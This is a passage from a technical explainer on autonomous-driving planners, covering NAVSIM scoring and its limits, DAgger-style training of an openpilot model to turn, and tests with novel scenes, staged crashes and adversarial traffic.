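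A real car cannot jump to its planned positions, so the condition with the controller is more realistic. The gain depends on the particular controller as well as the planner, so a developer who installs the same planner in a car with different controls would have to measure it again. The reversal does not show that reinforcement learning made these planners worse on real roads. Zhu and colleagues did not establish which part of the smoothing matters, and the other vehicles in their test did not react.

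NoRD and TOAD kept their gains in both conditions. With DriveSTA, a higher PDMS also went with better closed-loop driving. In the version trained on NAVSIM data alone, a second stage that refines the paths raised PDMS by only 0.4 points but the average score in the HUGSIM simulator from 36.9 to 44.0. However, it slightly lowered the HUGSIM score in the most extreme scenes.

### Eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

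Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark whose driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

| Planner | PDMS | Progress | Collision score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
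| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation with the driving score is 0.90 for PDMS, 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for the collision score. The PDMS correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is far better than the result for displacement error. But with only eight planners, the uncertainty is large. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.98 for PDMS and about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions.

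These correlations do not show that progress matters more than avoiding collisions. Six of the eight planners have collision scores between 98.1 and 98.6, near the maximum. In the original NAVSIM paper, three training runs of one planner, TransFuser, from different random starting points ranged from 97.7 to 98.0, so the six planners' order may be partly due to chance. Leaving out a single planner, SafeDrive, also raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to 0.67. The driving score gives heavy weight to finishing the route, so a measure of progress has an advantage in predicting it.

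SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises. Their own data offer little support for that explanation, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both had better driving scores on Bench2Drive. The scores in the table also come from a version of the test that counts slow driving separately. Differences in network size, sensors or training data could equally explain the result.

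A correlation across planners suggests that those with a higher PDMS tend to drive better, but not that training one planner to raise its PDMS will improve its driving. The correlation also has exceptions. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, garage had the lowest PDMS but the best results in AlpaSim, and some planners with high NAVSIM scores fail many turns in closed-loop simulation.

### What EPDMS repairs

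Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a second version of NAVSIM with an extended score, EPDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula for one plan as

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC) are now multipliers. Lane keeping (LK) drops to zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre line for two seconds. History comfort (HC) covers both the plan and the recorded motion before it, and extended comfort (EC) checks whether two successive plans lead to similar motion. If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, the planner gets full marks for that term. Cao and colleagues added this filter so that a planner does not lose points for faulty labels or for briefly using the opposite lane to pass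 an obstacle.

The full test also has a second stage, which measures how well a planner recovers from errors. Before any planner is tested, a program renders camera images from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner makes a new plan from each position. The test scores these plans and averages the scores, giving most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's first plan ended. It then multiplies the average by the first plan's score. The other vehicles now react, using IDM's rules.

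Across 83 planners in nuPlan, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Cao and colleagues had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support them, so the comparison does not validate most of the new terms.

The two-stage test also gives different results for the planners that Zhu and colleagues examined. NoRD's score rose from 17.8 to 25.7 after reinforcement learning. The changes for the other planners were within the uncertainty. ReCogDrive's score fell from 27.8 to 27.0 in the smaller version and from 26.3 to 25.5 in the larger one, and Qwen-Drive's rose from 30.3 to 30.6. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did leave the road less often after reinforcement learning, but their successive plans agreed much less. In the second stage, the smaller ReCogDrive model's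 extended comfort fell from 69 to 31. The altered positions do not fully explain the lost gains, because the planners had already lost them in the first stage, where Zhu and colleagues used rendered images of the original scenes instead of recorded images.

### What EPDMS still misses

EPDMS contains no term for stop signs. Its direction check does not apply at junctions and gives full marks if the car covers less than 2 m against the traffic in any one second, so a car moving the wrong way at walking pace can pass. Lane keeping is also not scored at junctions, where the marked centre lines may be unreliable, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains. The filter can hide real faults. If the human driver spent long enough in the opposite lane to fail the direction check, a planner that stays there for all four seconds also gets full marks for direction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving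 is not always a good standard for safety.

Most EPDMS terms still have only two or three values. Several of DiffusionDriveV2's candidates tied for the highest EPDMS in 269 of the 450 difficult scenes, almost as many scenes as with PDMS. The controller still smooths each plan before scoring. The reacting vehicles follow lane centre lines by simple rules. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

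Published EPDMS figures also need careful reading. Cao and colleagues advise against reporting the score on the older test scenes without the second stage, but many developers report it that way. *DriveFuture* (2026) lists two kinds of EPDMS separately because a correction to the human filter changed the results.

Including a term in the target can keep that term's score from falling. When TOAD searched for plans using a predicted score that included direction, its direction score rose slightly, from 99.3 to 99.4 on the original scenes. But a weighted total still lets gains in one term offset losses in another. With extra training scenes, a one-stage version of DriveSTA raised its two-stage EPDMS from 50.8 to 56.1, while its extended comfort in the second stage fell from 70.6 to 32.3. Extended comfort, which measures whether successive plans agree, has a weight of 2 out of 16, so a planner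 whose plans never agree can still score 87.5 out of 100 in each stage, or 76.6 once the test multiplies the two.

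## Training on the model's own mistakes: an openpilot model learns to turn

A program chose the altered starting positions in NAVSIM's newer test before any planner ran, so they may differ from the positions a planner reaches through its own errors. To prepare a model for its own errors, developers can let it drive during training and show it the correct response wherever it ends up.

### How errors compound

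Researchers use the term compounding error for the way a model's small errors lead it into unfamiliar positions, where it makes further errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions that each cost between 0 and 1, and that the model $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert reaches. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

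$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In the Odyssey simulator, models act ten times a second and the longest drives contain 1,000 decisions. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound limits the extra cost of such a drive to 1,000. The total cost cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound is uninformative.

The square arises because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake and leaves more time for further mistakes after it. If a car makes its first mistake with a probability of 0.001 at each decision and gets everything wrong from then on, it makes on average about 5 wrong decisions in a drive of 100 decisions, but about 368 in a drive of 1,000.

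A much lower bound holds if the model rarely disagrees with the expert in the situations that the model itself reaches. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the error rate there, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

With $u = 1$ and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost over 1,000 decisions is at most 1. The value of $u$ is small when the expert can quickly return to normal driving, as after a drift towards the edge of the lane. If no driver could undo the mistake, as when a car pulls out in front of a lorry, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also differ, because a model that errs in 0.1% of recorded situations may err far more often in those its own driving leads to, and imitation from recordings does not prevent this.

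### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data in the situations that the model reaches:

1. The expert drives, and a first model learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The model drives, and a program records every situation it gets into. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor model does not spend the whole round in situations that a better one would never meet.
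3. For each recorded situation, the expert supplies the action that it would have taken.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new model trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the model that does best in validation.

DAgger can use the same cost formula as ordinary imitation, because it only changes the situations over which training averages the cost. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the models satisfies the linear bound, apart from an added constant. The error rate in that bound is the lowest that any single model could achieve on all the collected data, so the network must be able to copy the expert in odd situations too. The proof also assumes that the cost is strongly convex and so has a single lowest point. A neural network's cost is generally not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not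 carry over directly to modern driving models.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary imitation, more expert laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, an imitation model often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Models trained on their own attempts learned to get free.

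### Turns on NAVSIM and in closed loop

On ordinary turns, a model's results from positions a human driver reached can differ greatly from its results from positions it reached itself. LaWanle, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues released in November 2026, contains 269 turns of about 90 degrees from the closed-loop simulators AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. A model fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light does not count as a failure.

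For comparison, the team selected 2,406 NAVSIM scenes in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. The plans of AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage succeeded in 86% to 95% of these scenes, under a stricter rule that includes red lights. The table gives the share of turns passed in closed loop. The post-trained openpilot model is the team's own.

| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
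|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| openpilot, post-trained | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Collisions with other vehicles ended only about a tenth of the failed turns among the six released models. Several models also had trouble specifically with turns. The models garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR completed 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road on Odyssey.

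NAVSIM's turns are easier partly because the car is already turning at the start of about half the scenes, and almost every plan continues the turn. The test also lasts only four seconds, so a plan that goes straight on at the beginning of a turn rarely leaves the road and scores almost as well as a plan that turns.

### A few degrees at the junction

To find out where turns go wrong, the team drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The failed drives separated from the successful ones inside the junction, not on the approach. The models had removed most of the differences between starts before they reached the junction. Ten metres before it, four in five cars were heading within 2 degrees of the successful ones, but two in five of these cars still failed. Five metres into the junction,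 the failing car had the larger heading error in 82% of the pairs the team compared.

The team then changed the car's heading directly, testing each model on turns it normally passed. Rotating the car by 4 degrees towards the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and the post-trained openpilot model fail 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed none of its 44 turns after this rotation, but it failed 14 after a rotation towards the outside. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. A 4-degree rotation can cause more failures because it puts the car 70 cm off course after 10 m if the model does not correct it.

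In the reverse experiment, the team took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's heading error relative to the human path, typically 1 or 2 degrees, before the controller received it. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded. With rotations of the same size in a random direction, 3 did. The result shows that the models had corrected their heading too little, but the rotation can't be used as a fix because it requires the human path, which no model has when it drives.

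These results fit compounding error only in part. In a junction, 2% to 3% of garage's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path or went straight on when it planned from the human driver's positions, compared with 12% when it planned from its own. But the first bad plan in a failed turn typically came when the car was only 0.2 to 0.5 m from the human path, closer than cars often were on turns they passed. The models could therefore fail without drifting far from the training data, at least in position.

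Other turns fail because the models have learned shortcuts of the same kind as copying the current speed, which they would have learned even if errors did not accumulate. WA-JEPA often drives straight on when instructed to turn. At T-junctions, its plans for "left" and "right" end in headings less than a degree apart. In its training data, the car's past motion already revealed 78% of the turns, and the images usually showed the rest, so the model could reach a low cost without using the instruction. DrivoR follows the instruction mainly below 3 m/s, probably because the human drivers in its data had already slowed down when they began to turn. It was typically driving at 8.6 m/s when it reached the HUGSIM junctions where it failed to turn. When the team repeated 110 of these missed turns, from seven junctions, and told the model it was driving at 2 m/s, it turned in 63 of them.

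### Post-training openpilot

The model that the team taught to turn comes from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system made by the company comma.ai. Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead, but comma.ai did not design it for turns at junctions.

Openpilot's developer, comma.ai, already trains its driving models on their own driving. In *openpilot 0.11*, the company describes a version trained in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Recent copies of the driving model drove there under random disturbances and learned to predict the actions that the simulator network output. Models trained in an earlier, hand-coded simulator had learned to exploit its artefacts, so training in a simulator can create new shortcuts while it removes compounding error.

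For *Lao Siji* (November 2026), Gao and colleagues left openpilot's image processing unchanged and trained only the layers after it, about 5% of the parameters. They added inputs for the route and the car's own motion. In the first stage, the model trained on 103,000 frames of human driving from nuPlan, and on 70,000 of them again from slightly shifted positions. In the second stage, the model drove through simulated scenes in five rounds. After each round, the team retrained it from openpilot's original weights on all the data collected so far. The whole process took about 36 hours of computing on one graphics card.

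The expert in this version of DAgger is a program with access to the map, which the team calls a map teacher. For most situations the model reached, it calculated a smooth path back to the human driver's position in the lane. It chose the quickest return, over 2 to 3 seconds, that kept sideways acceleration below 4 m/s². It provided no path if the car was more than 5 m or 60 degrees off, or if the return would pass an obstacle more closely than the human had. The teacher corrected only the line of the path. It kept or raised the speed in the model's own plan, but never lowered it.

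### The four loss terms

Two of the five rounds supplied no path from the teacher, so the cost function had to work with and without a target:

$$L = L_{\text{imit}} + 3\,L_{\text{cons}} + 30\,L_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_b\,L_{\text{body}}$$

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{imit}}$ | Differences in position and heading between the plan and the target path, which comes from the human driver or the map teacher |
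| $L_{\text{cons}}$ | The same differences from the original openpilot plan, on samples without the new inputs |
| $L_{\text{dist}}$ | Changes in openpilot's other outputs, including its estimate of the vehicle ahead |
| $L_{\text{body}}$ | Too little space between the car's body and the road edge or other road users |

The last weight, $\lambda_b$, is 30 on samples from the simulator and 10 on recorded ones. The term is a hinge, which is zero until the clearance $d$ falls below a threshold:

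$$L_{\text{body}} = \max(0,\ 0.3\ \text{m} - d)$$

A plan that passes 10 cm from the kerb has a penalty of 0.2 before weighting, and moving it another 20 cm away brings the penalty to zero. In the first of the five rounds, the team also penalised entering oncoming lanes or lanes off the route.

A model could lower such a penalty by stopping before it reaches the narrow place, as in the earlier example of the gap between two parked cars. The team prevented this by changing the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the penalty with respect to a planned position and $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the path, training uses only

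$$g_\perp = (g \cdot n)\,n$$

This component can move a planned position left or right, but not forwards or backwards. The penalty can therefore bend the path but not shorten it, so it never teaches the model to slow down. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the cost still rises as the plan runs into it, but most of the gradient points back along the path, and training discards that part.

### Which parts of the training helped

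The original openpilot model passed 19% of the turns in AlpaSim. The share rose to 51% after training on recordings and to 76% after training on the model's own driving. Gao and colleagues also tested the model in two simulators they had not used for training, where the share rose from 11% to 56% (Odyssey) and from 3% to 47% (HUGSIM). When the team left out the samples that paired the model's own positions with the teacher's paths, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points in each of the three simulators.

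The HUGSIM result is stronger evidence of transfer than the Odyssey result, because 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes share driving logs with the training data. The team found no sign that this overlap had helped, though its comparison could have missed a moderate advantage. In Odyssey, the second stage helped mainly by getting the car as far as the junction. On turns the model reached both before and after this stage, the gain was only 2 points, well within the statistical uncertainty.

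*Lao Siji* removed one part of the system at a time and measured the AlpaSim score over 433 scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road or route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with a maximum of 1. The complete system averaged 0.907.

| Part removed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Own-driving samples with a path from the teacher | −0.117 |
| Recorded scenes shown from shifted positions | −0.063 |
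| Clearance penalty on samples without a teacher's path | −0.007 |
| Speed limit based on the vehicle ahead | −0.150 |

Changes of less than about 0.02 could be due to chance, so applying the clearance penalty to those samples had no measurable effect. In an earlier experiment without the map teacher, samples from the model's own driving raised the score by 0.111, and most of this gain disappeared when the team switched the penalty off. The penalty can apparently replace some of what a teacher provides, but it is largely redundant once the teacher's paths are available. The later experiment does not fully settle this, because the team kept the same penalty on the samples that had a teacher's path.

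More imitation of human drivers did not help. Longer training on recordings gave the model the lowest displacement error among the related models, but did not measurably improve closed-loop driving. It also led to more at-fault collisions and road departures. Four similar variants each added between 3 and 18 such failures, and the longer-trained model added the most. Training directly on the human drives from the simulator's scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Gao and colleagues point out that when the car is somewhere the human never was, the recording describes a different position and a different moment in the traffic.

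### Braking by rule

In the finished system, a rule-based layer takes the path from the model's plan and chooses the car's speed as the lowest of three values: a cruising speed, a limit for the curve ahead and a limit based on the vehicle in front. The last limit uses openpilot's original estimate of that vehicle, which the term $L_{\text{dist}}$ was meant to preserve.

Without this limit, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76. No change to training had a comparable effect. The number stayed between 12 and 18 whichever part of the training the team removed, and the five rounds of driving did not reduce it. This is to be expected, since neither the teacher nor the clearance penalty trained the model to slow down. The experiments did not test whether DAgger could teach braking.

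The layer also explains the model's lead over garage, which scored 0.774 in AlpaSim. When the simulator's controller received the openpilot model's plan directly, without the layer, the model scored 0.785, which is too close to garage's score to show which is better. The improvement in turns does not depend on the layer in the same way, since removing it changed the share of AlpaSim turns passed by only 4 percentage points, which is within the uncertainty. Training on the model's own driving therefore improved steering, while the protection against running into the car ahead came from an existing rule that the team kept.

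### Recovery data and ordinary turns

After this training, the model still failed a quarter of the turns in AlpaSim and about half of those in the other two simulators. Small heading errors in junctions seemed to be the cause, so Gao and colleagues tried to supply more examples of them. They pushed the car off its line at junctions in the training scenes and had the map teacher show how to steer back. These recovery data resemble the invented mistakes in ChauffeurNet, except that here the car was driving in a simulator when it was pushed.

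The model learned to handle the situations shown in its new training examples. It completed 23 of 27 turns in which the team pushed the car, while a control model trained for just as long without the new data completed 14. On ordinary turns it was no better than the control in any simulator, and in HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

The model had learned to use the route input to return to its course. When the team shifted the route sideways by 1.75 m, the plan moved by about 67 cm, compared with 30 cm for the control. Relying on the route works in AlpaSim's training scenes, where the route is accurate. In Odyssey, the route often lies outside the lane at corners, and the model completed only 2 of 12 turns that it had driven without trouble before the extra training. With an accurate route, it completed 11. As with garage's route points, the model relied on a cue that lowered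 the training cost but was unreliable elsewhere.

The team then repeated the exercise with deliberately inaccurate routes. The new model relied on the route no more than the control did, and it still completed 21 of the 27 turns with a push. It also passed more ordinary turns in Odyssey than a control trained for half as long. Most of that gain came from longer training rather than the recovery data, since a control trained on the old data for the same number of steps as the new model improved about as much.

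It is unclear why the model learned so little about ordinary turns from the pushes. The developer chooses the size and timing of the error that each push creates, whereas the model's own errors may arise in scenes that it misreads. In those scenes, it would need to recognise the error as well as know how to steer out of it. Most of these experiments also used a single training run, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

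### What robot arms add

Research on robot arms suggests that compounding error does not explain every case in which a model has a low imitation cost but behaves badly. Robots trained by imitation often do better with action chunking, in which they choose a series of actions at once and carry it out without looking again. A common explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up. For example, chunks of 25 actions reduce 1,000 decisions to 40.

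Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* with models that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, these models did at least as well as action chunking, so the number of decisions could not be the reason. They also found that a person's action was easier to predict from what the robot had observed ten steps earlier than from the current observation. People seem to act with a delay, or to follow plans that can't be inferred from the current observation. Lazzati and colleagues still count reduced compounding error as one of several benefits of chunking, since acting on older observations also reduces it.

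*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, October 2026) reproduced the effect with a scripted robot arm that moves somewhat like a person. Models that chose each action from the current state failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Models that chose 25 actions at once, covering half a second, did far better. To separate the causes, Park and Levine changed the script so that it made a new plan at every step instead of following a hidden one. The gap shrank but did not close, which suggests that hidden plans and compounding error both contribute.

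Human drivers also follow plans that a camera image does not show, so the same problem could affect driving models. But planning frequency did not cause the failed turns that Gao and colleagues examined. Having garage replan at every simulator step, instead of twice a second, fixed 3 of 12 failed turns, while a trivial change to its inputs fixed 4.

Two further experiments by Park and Levine show that the imitation cost can be a poor measure of how well a model performs. Giving a model its past states as well as the current one lowered its error on the demonstrations but made it complete fewer tasks, even with unlimited data. In the other experiment, they multiplied some of the inputs by 10 or by 0.1, which changes their scale but not the information in them. The resulting models had almost identical training and validation errors but very different success rates. Their errors in the states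 they reached themselves matched the success rates better. To measure those errors, the researchers needed an expert that can supply the right action wherever the model ends up, and DAgger needs the same kind of expert for training.

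## Testing scenes that the training data do not contain

A model that trains on its own driving learns to recover from its errors, but only on the roads and in the traffic in the simulator. If neither the recordings nor the simulator include an animal on the road, the training cost includes no errors from such a scene, so developers need another way to find out how the model responds. They can build unfamiliar scenes by hand, stage crashes, have a program search for dangerous traffic, or measure how unfamiliar the input is while the car drives.

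### Roundabouts, crash sites and animals

The simplest test uses places left out of the training data. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained models on a rule-based driver's trips in one CARLA town. They then tested the models on CARNOVEL, a set of roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that had not appeared in training. Two earlier imitation methods had completed almost every trip in the usual CARLA test, which moves a model from that town to a second one, but they completed only 8% and 20% of trips on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

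In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan by altering recorded nuPlan scenes. They added traffic cones, parked cars, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who step out as the car approaches, or moved the destination so that the car has to change lanes. On interPlan's 80 scenes, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 42 out of 100, compared with 92 on ordinary scenes. Five learned planners that had trained only on ordinary nuPlan scenes scored between 50 and 75 on such scenes and between 4 and 25 on interPlan.

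A planner can score low on interPlan without driving dangerously. A car that waits behind an obstacle until time runs out scores zero, the same as a car that crashes. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it never reached the goal lane in the 30 lane-change scenes, but it caused no collisions there. The learned planner Urban Driver avoided collisions in only 47% of those scenes. When a language model chose the manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carried it out, the overall score rose to 53. However, the car sometimes switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck.

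Comparing two sets of scenes doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar element and how much from harder roads or denser traffic. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a change that standard CARLA lacks, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table shows the share of routes that five of the planners completed successfully.

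| Planner | Input | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact list of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across the seven learned models in the study, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The expert's result shows that the altered routes are drivable, but not that rules generalise better, because the team had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenes.

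PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so poor image recognition cannot explain its failures. Where trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, its combined score for driving and success fell by 69.5%, the largest drop of any learned model in the table. In one such scene, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. In another group of scenes, a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way, and the combined score of each of the four learned models in the table fell from about 100 to 0. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned patterns specific to CARLA instead of a general concept of an obstacle. Such patterns are shortcuts, like copying the current speed.

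Hand-built tests contain only the dangers their designers thought of, and their scenes are often related. *World Models as Adversaries* extends interPlan with 80 further scenes, but these are eight variations on each of ten originals, so an oddity in one original can affect eight results.

Errors in the simulator can also look like errors in driving. Hallgarten and colleagues inspected the 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28, the simulation was at fault. The car began the scene off the road or too close to an obstacle, an object suddenly appeared in front of it, or another vehicle did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. Ten more scenes involved collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles that did not react to the car. The remaining 13 showed plain planning errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line.

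### Choosing a model by its test score

Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on the new scenes, but developers can still bias the results by using test scores to choose between models. Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of a model, each of which would complete 60% of such routes in the long run. On 100 independent routes, their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would on average score about 69%. Publishing only that score would overstate the model's ability by about nine points. DriveSTA's published NAVSIM scores have this kind of bias. Testing the chosen model on a second set of scenes, used only once after all choices are final, would remove it.

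Many tests use scenarios that the models have already seen in training. Filos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the CARLA challenge let models train on the same scenarios it tested. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the same problem in the prominent CARLA benchmarks in 2026. They permit models pretrained on large collections of internet images or text, because nobody can trace everything those collections contain.

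### Staged crashes in reconstructed streets

CARLA's scenes are computer graphics. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, staged dangerous events in real streets instead. They trained a neural renderer on recorded drives from nuScenes, so that it could draw the camera images from new positions and with other vehicles moved. In each scenario, one vehicle stands in the car's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it will crash after about four seconds. The score follows the five-star scale of European crash tests:

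$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{without a collision} \\ 4\,\max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{with a collision} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed, and $v_r$ is what the impact speed would have been if the car had done nothing. A crash at half of $v_r$ scores 2.

The team tested UniAD and VAD with and without a final step that moves the planned path away from other road users. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes only if UniAD detects something within two seconds' travel ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

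| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, plan from the network | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, plan from the network | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with the final step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with the final step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The networks drove into stationary vehicles that they had detected. At distances of 5 to 15 m, UniAD located the stationary vehicle 97% of the time. The braking rule used the same detections and avoided most of these crashes. It failed in the other scenarios partly because braking cannot prevent a head-on collision, although it reduced the impact speed.

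VAD's result is especially relevant to the choice of cost function because its training cost already penalises plans that conflict with its own detections and predictions. Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that what the model learned from these penalties did not generalise to the staged scenes. A likely reason is that the recorded drivers did not crash, so the penalties rarely had any effect in training. The lack of crashes in recorded driving also led ChauffeurNet's developers to invent driving mistakes for training.

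The final step helped most with stationary vehicles. However, it adjusts each planned position separately, and in some runs it made the car steer towards the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact. Later planners have done better on oncoming vehicles. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 out of 5 in those scenes, compared with 1.44 for VAD with the final step.

The team tested whether the artificial images caused the failures by giving both planners real and rendered images of the original drives. UniAD's displacement error three seconds ahead rose only from 1.16 m to 1.24 m, and its detection score hardly changed. VAD's detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The rendered images have visible faults when an object is very close or the car is far from the recorded path, so they are less reliable where they matter most. The renderer also cannot draw moving pedestrians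 or rain, the other vehicle does not react to the car, and all the scenarios come from 14 recorded drives. Ljungbergh and colleagues therefore treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient for safe driving.

### Traffic that searches for a collision

A program can also look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. In *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), it alters recorded traffic to endanger the particular model under training. The team took 500 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public recordings. For each scene the program keeps the first second and asks a motion-prediction network for 32 paths that one other vehicle might take over the next eight. It compares every path with the model's last five drives through the scene and calculates

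$$P(\text{path}) \sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\text{drive}_j)\,c_j$$

The factor $c_j$ is zero if the path does not hit drive $j$, and otherwise a positive number that is smaller for later collisions. The other vehicle then follows the path with the highest value. Since the first factor measures how plausible the path is, the most aggressive path does not always have the highest value. If the five drives are equally likely, a path with a probability of 3% that hits all of them has a higher value than one with a probability of 10% that hits a single drive at about the same time.

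The model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and penalised collisions. All four versions below used the same reward and penalty and differed only in the traffic they trained in. The team trained them on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100.

| Traffic in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic |
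|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Training on updated attacks reduced crashes without making the car noticeably more cautious, whereas training on hand-written attacks lowered its route completion by ten points. The drop in crashes in recorded traffic is stronger evidence of generalisation than the drop in adversarial scenes, because the same program generated the adversarial scenes for both training and testing.

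Crash rates in adversarial traffic are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often a car will crash on the road. The program picks each path because it leads to a crash, and some of these crashes are unavoidable. A low crash rate would not prove that a model is safe either, because the program can miss other dangers. It controls only one vehicle, considers 32 paths and does not change what pedestrians and cyclists do.

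### Frequent danger with smaller weights

A test that is meant to estimate a crash rate has to correct for how often it stages each danger. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 km, and that the car under test crashes in 2% of these encounters. It then has two such crashes per million kilometres, and an ordinary simulation would need 50 million km to produce 100 of them. If the simulator stages a cut-in every 2 km instead, 10,000 km are enough. Cut-ins are then 5,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash:

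$$\frac{100 \times \tfrac{1}{5{,}000}}{10{,}000\ \text{km}} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}}$$

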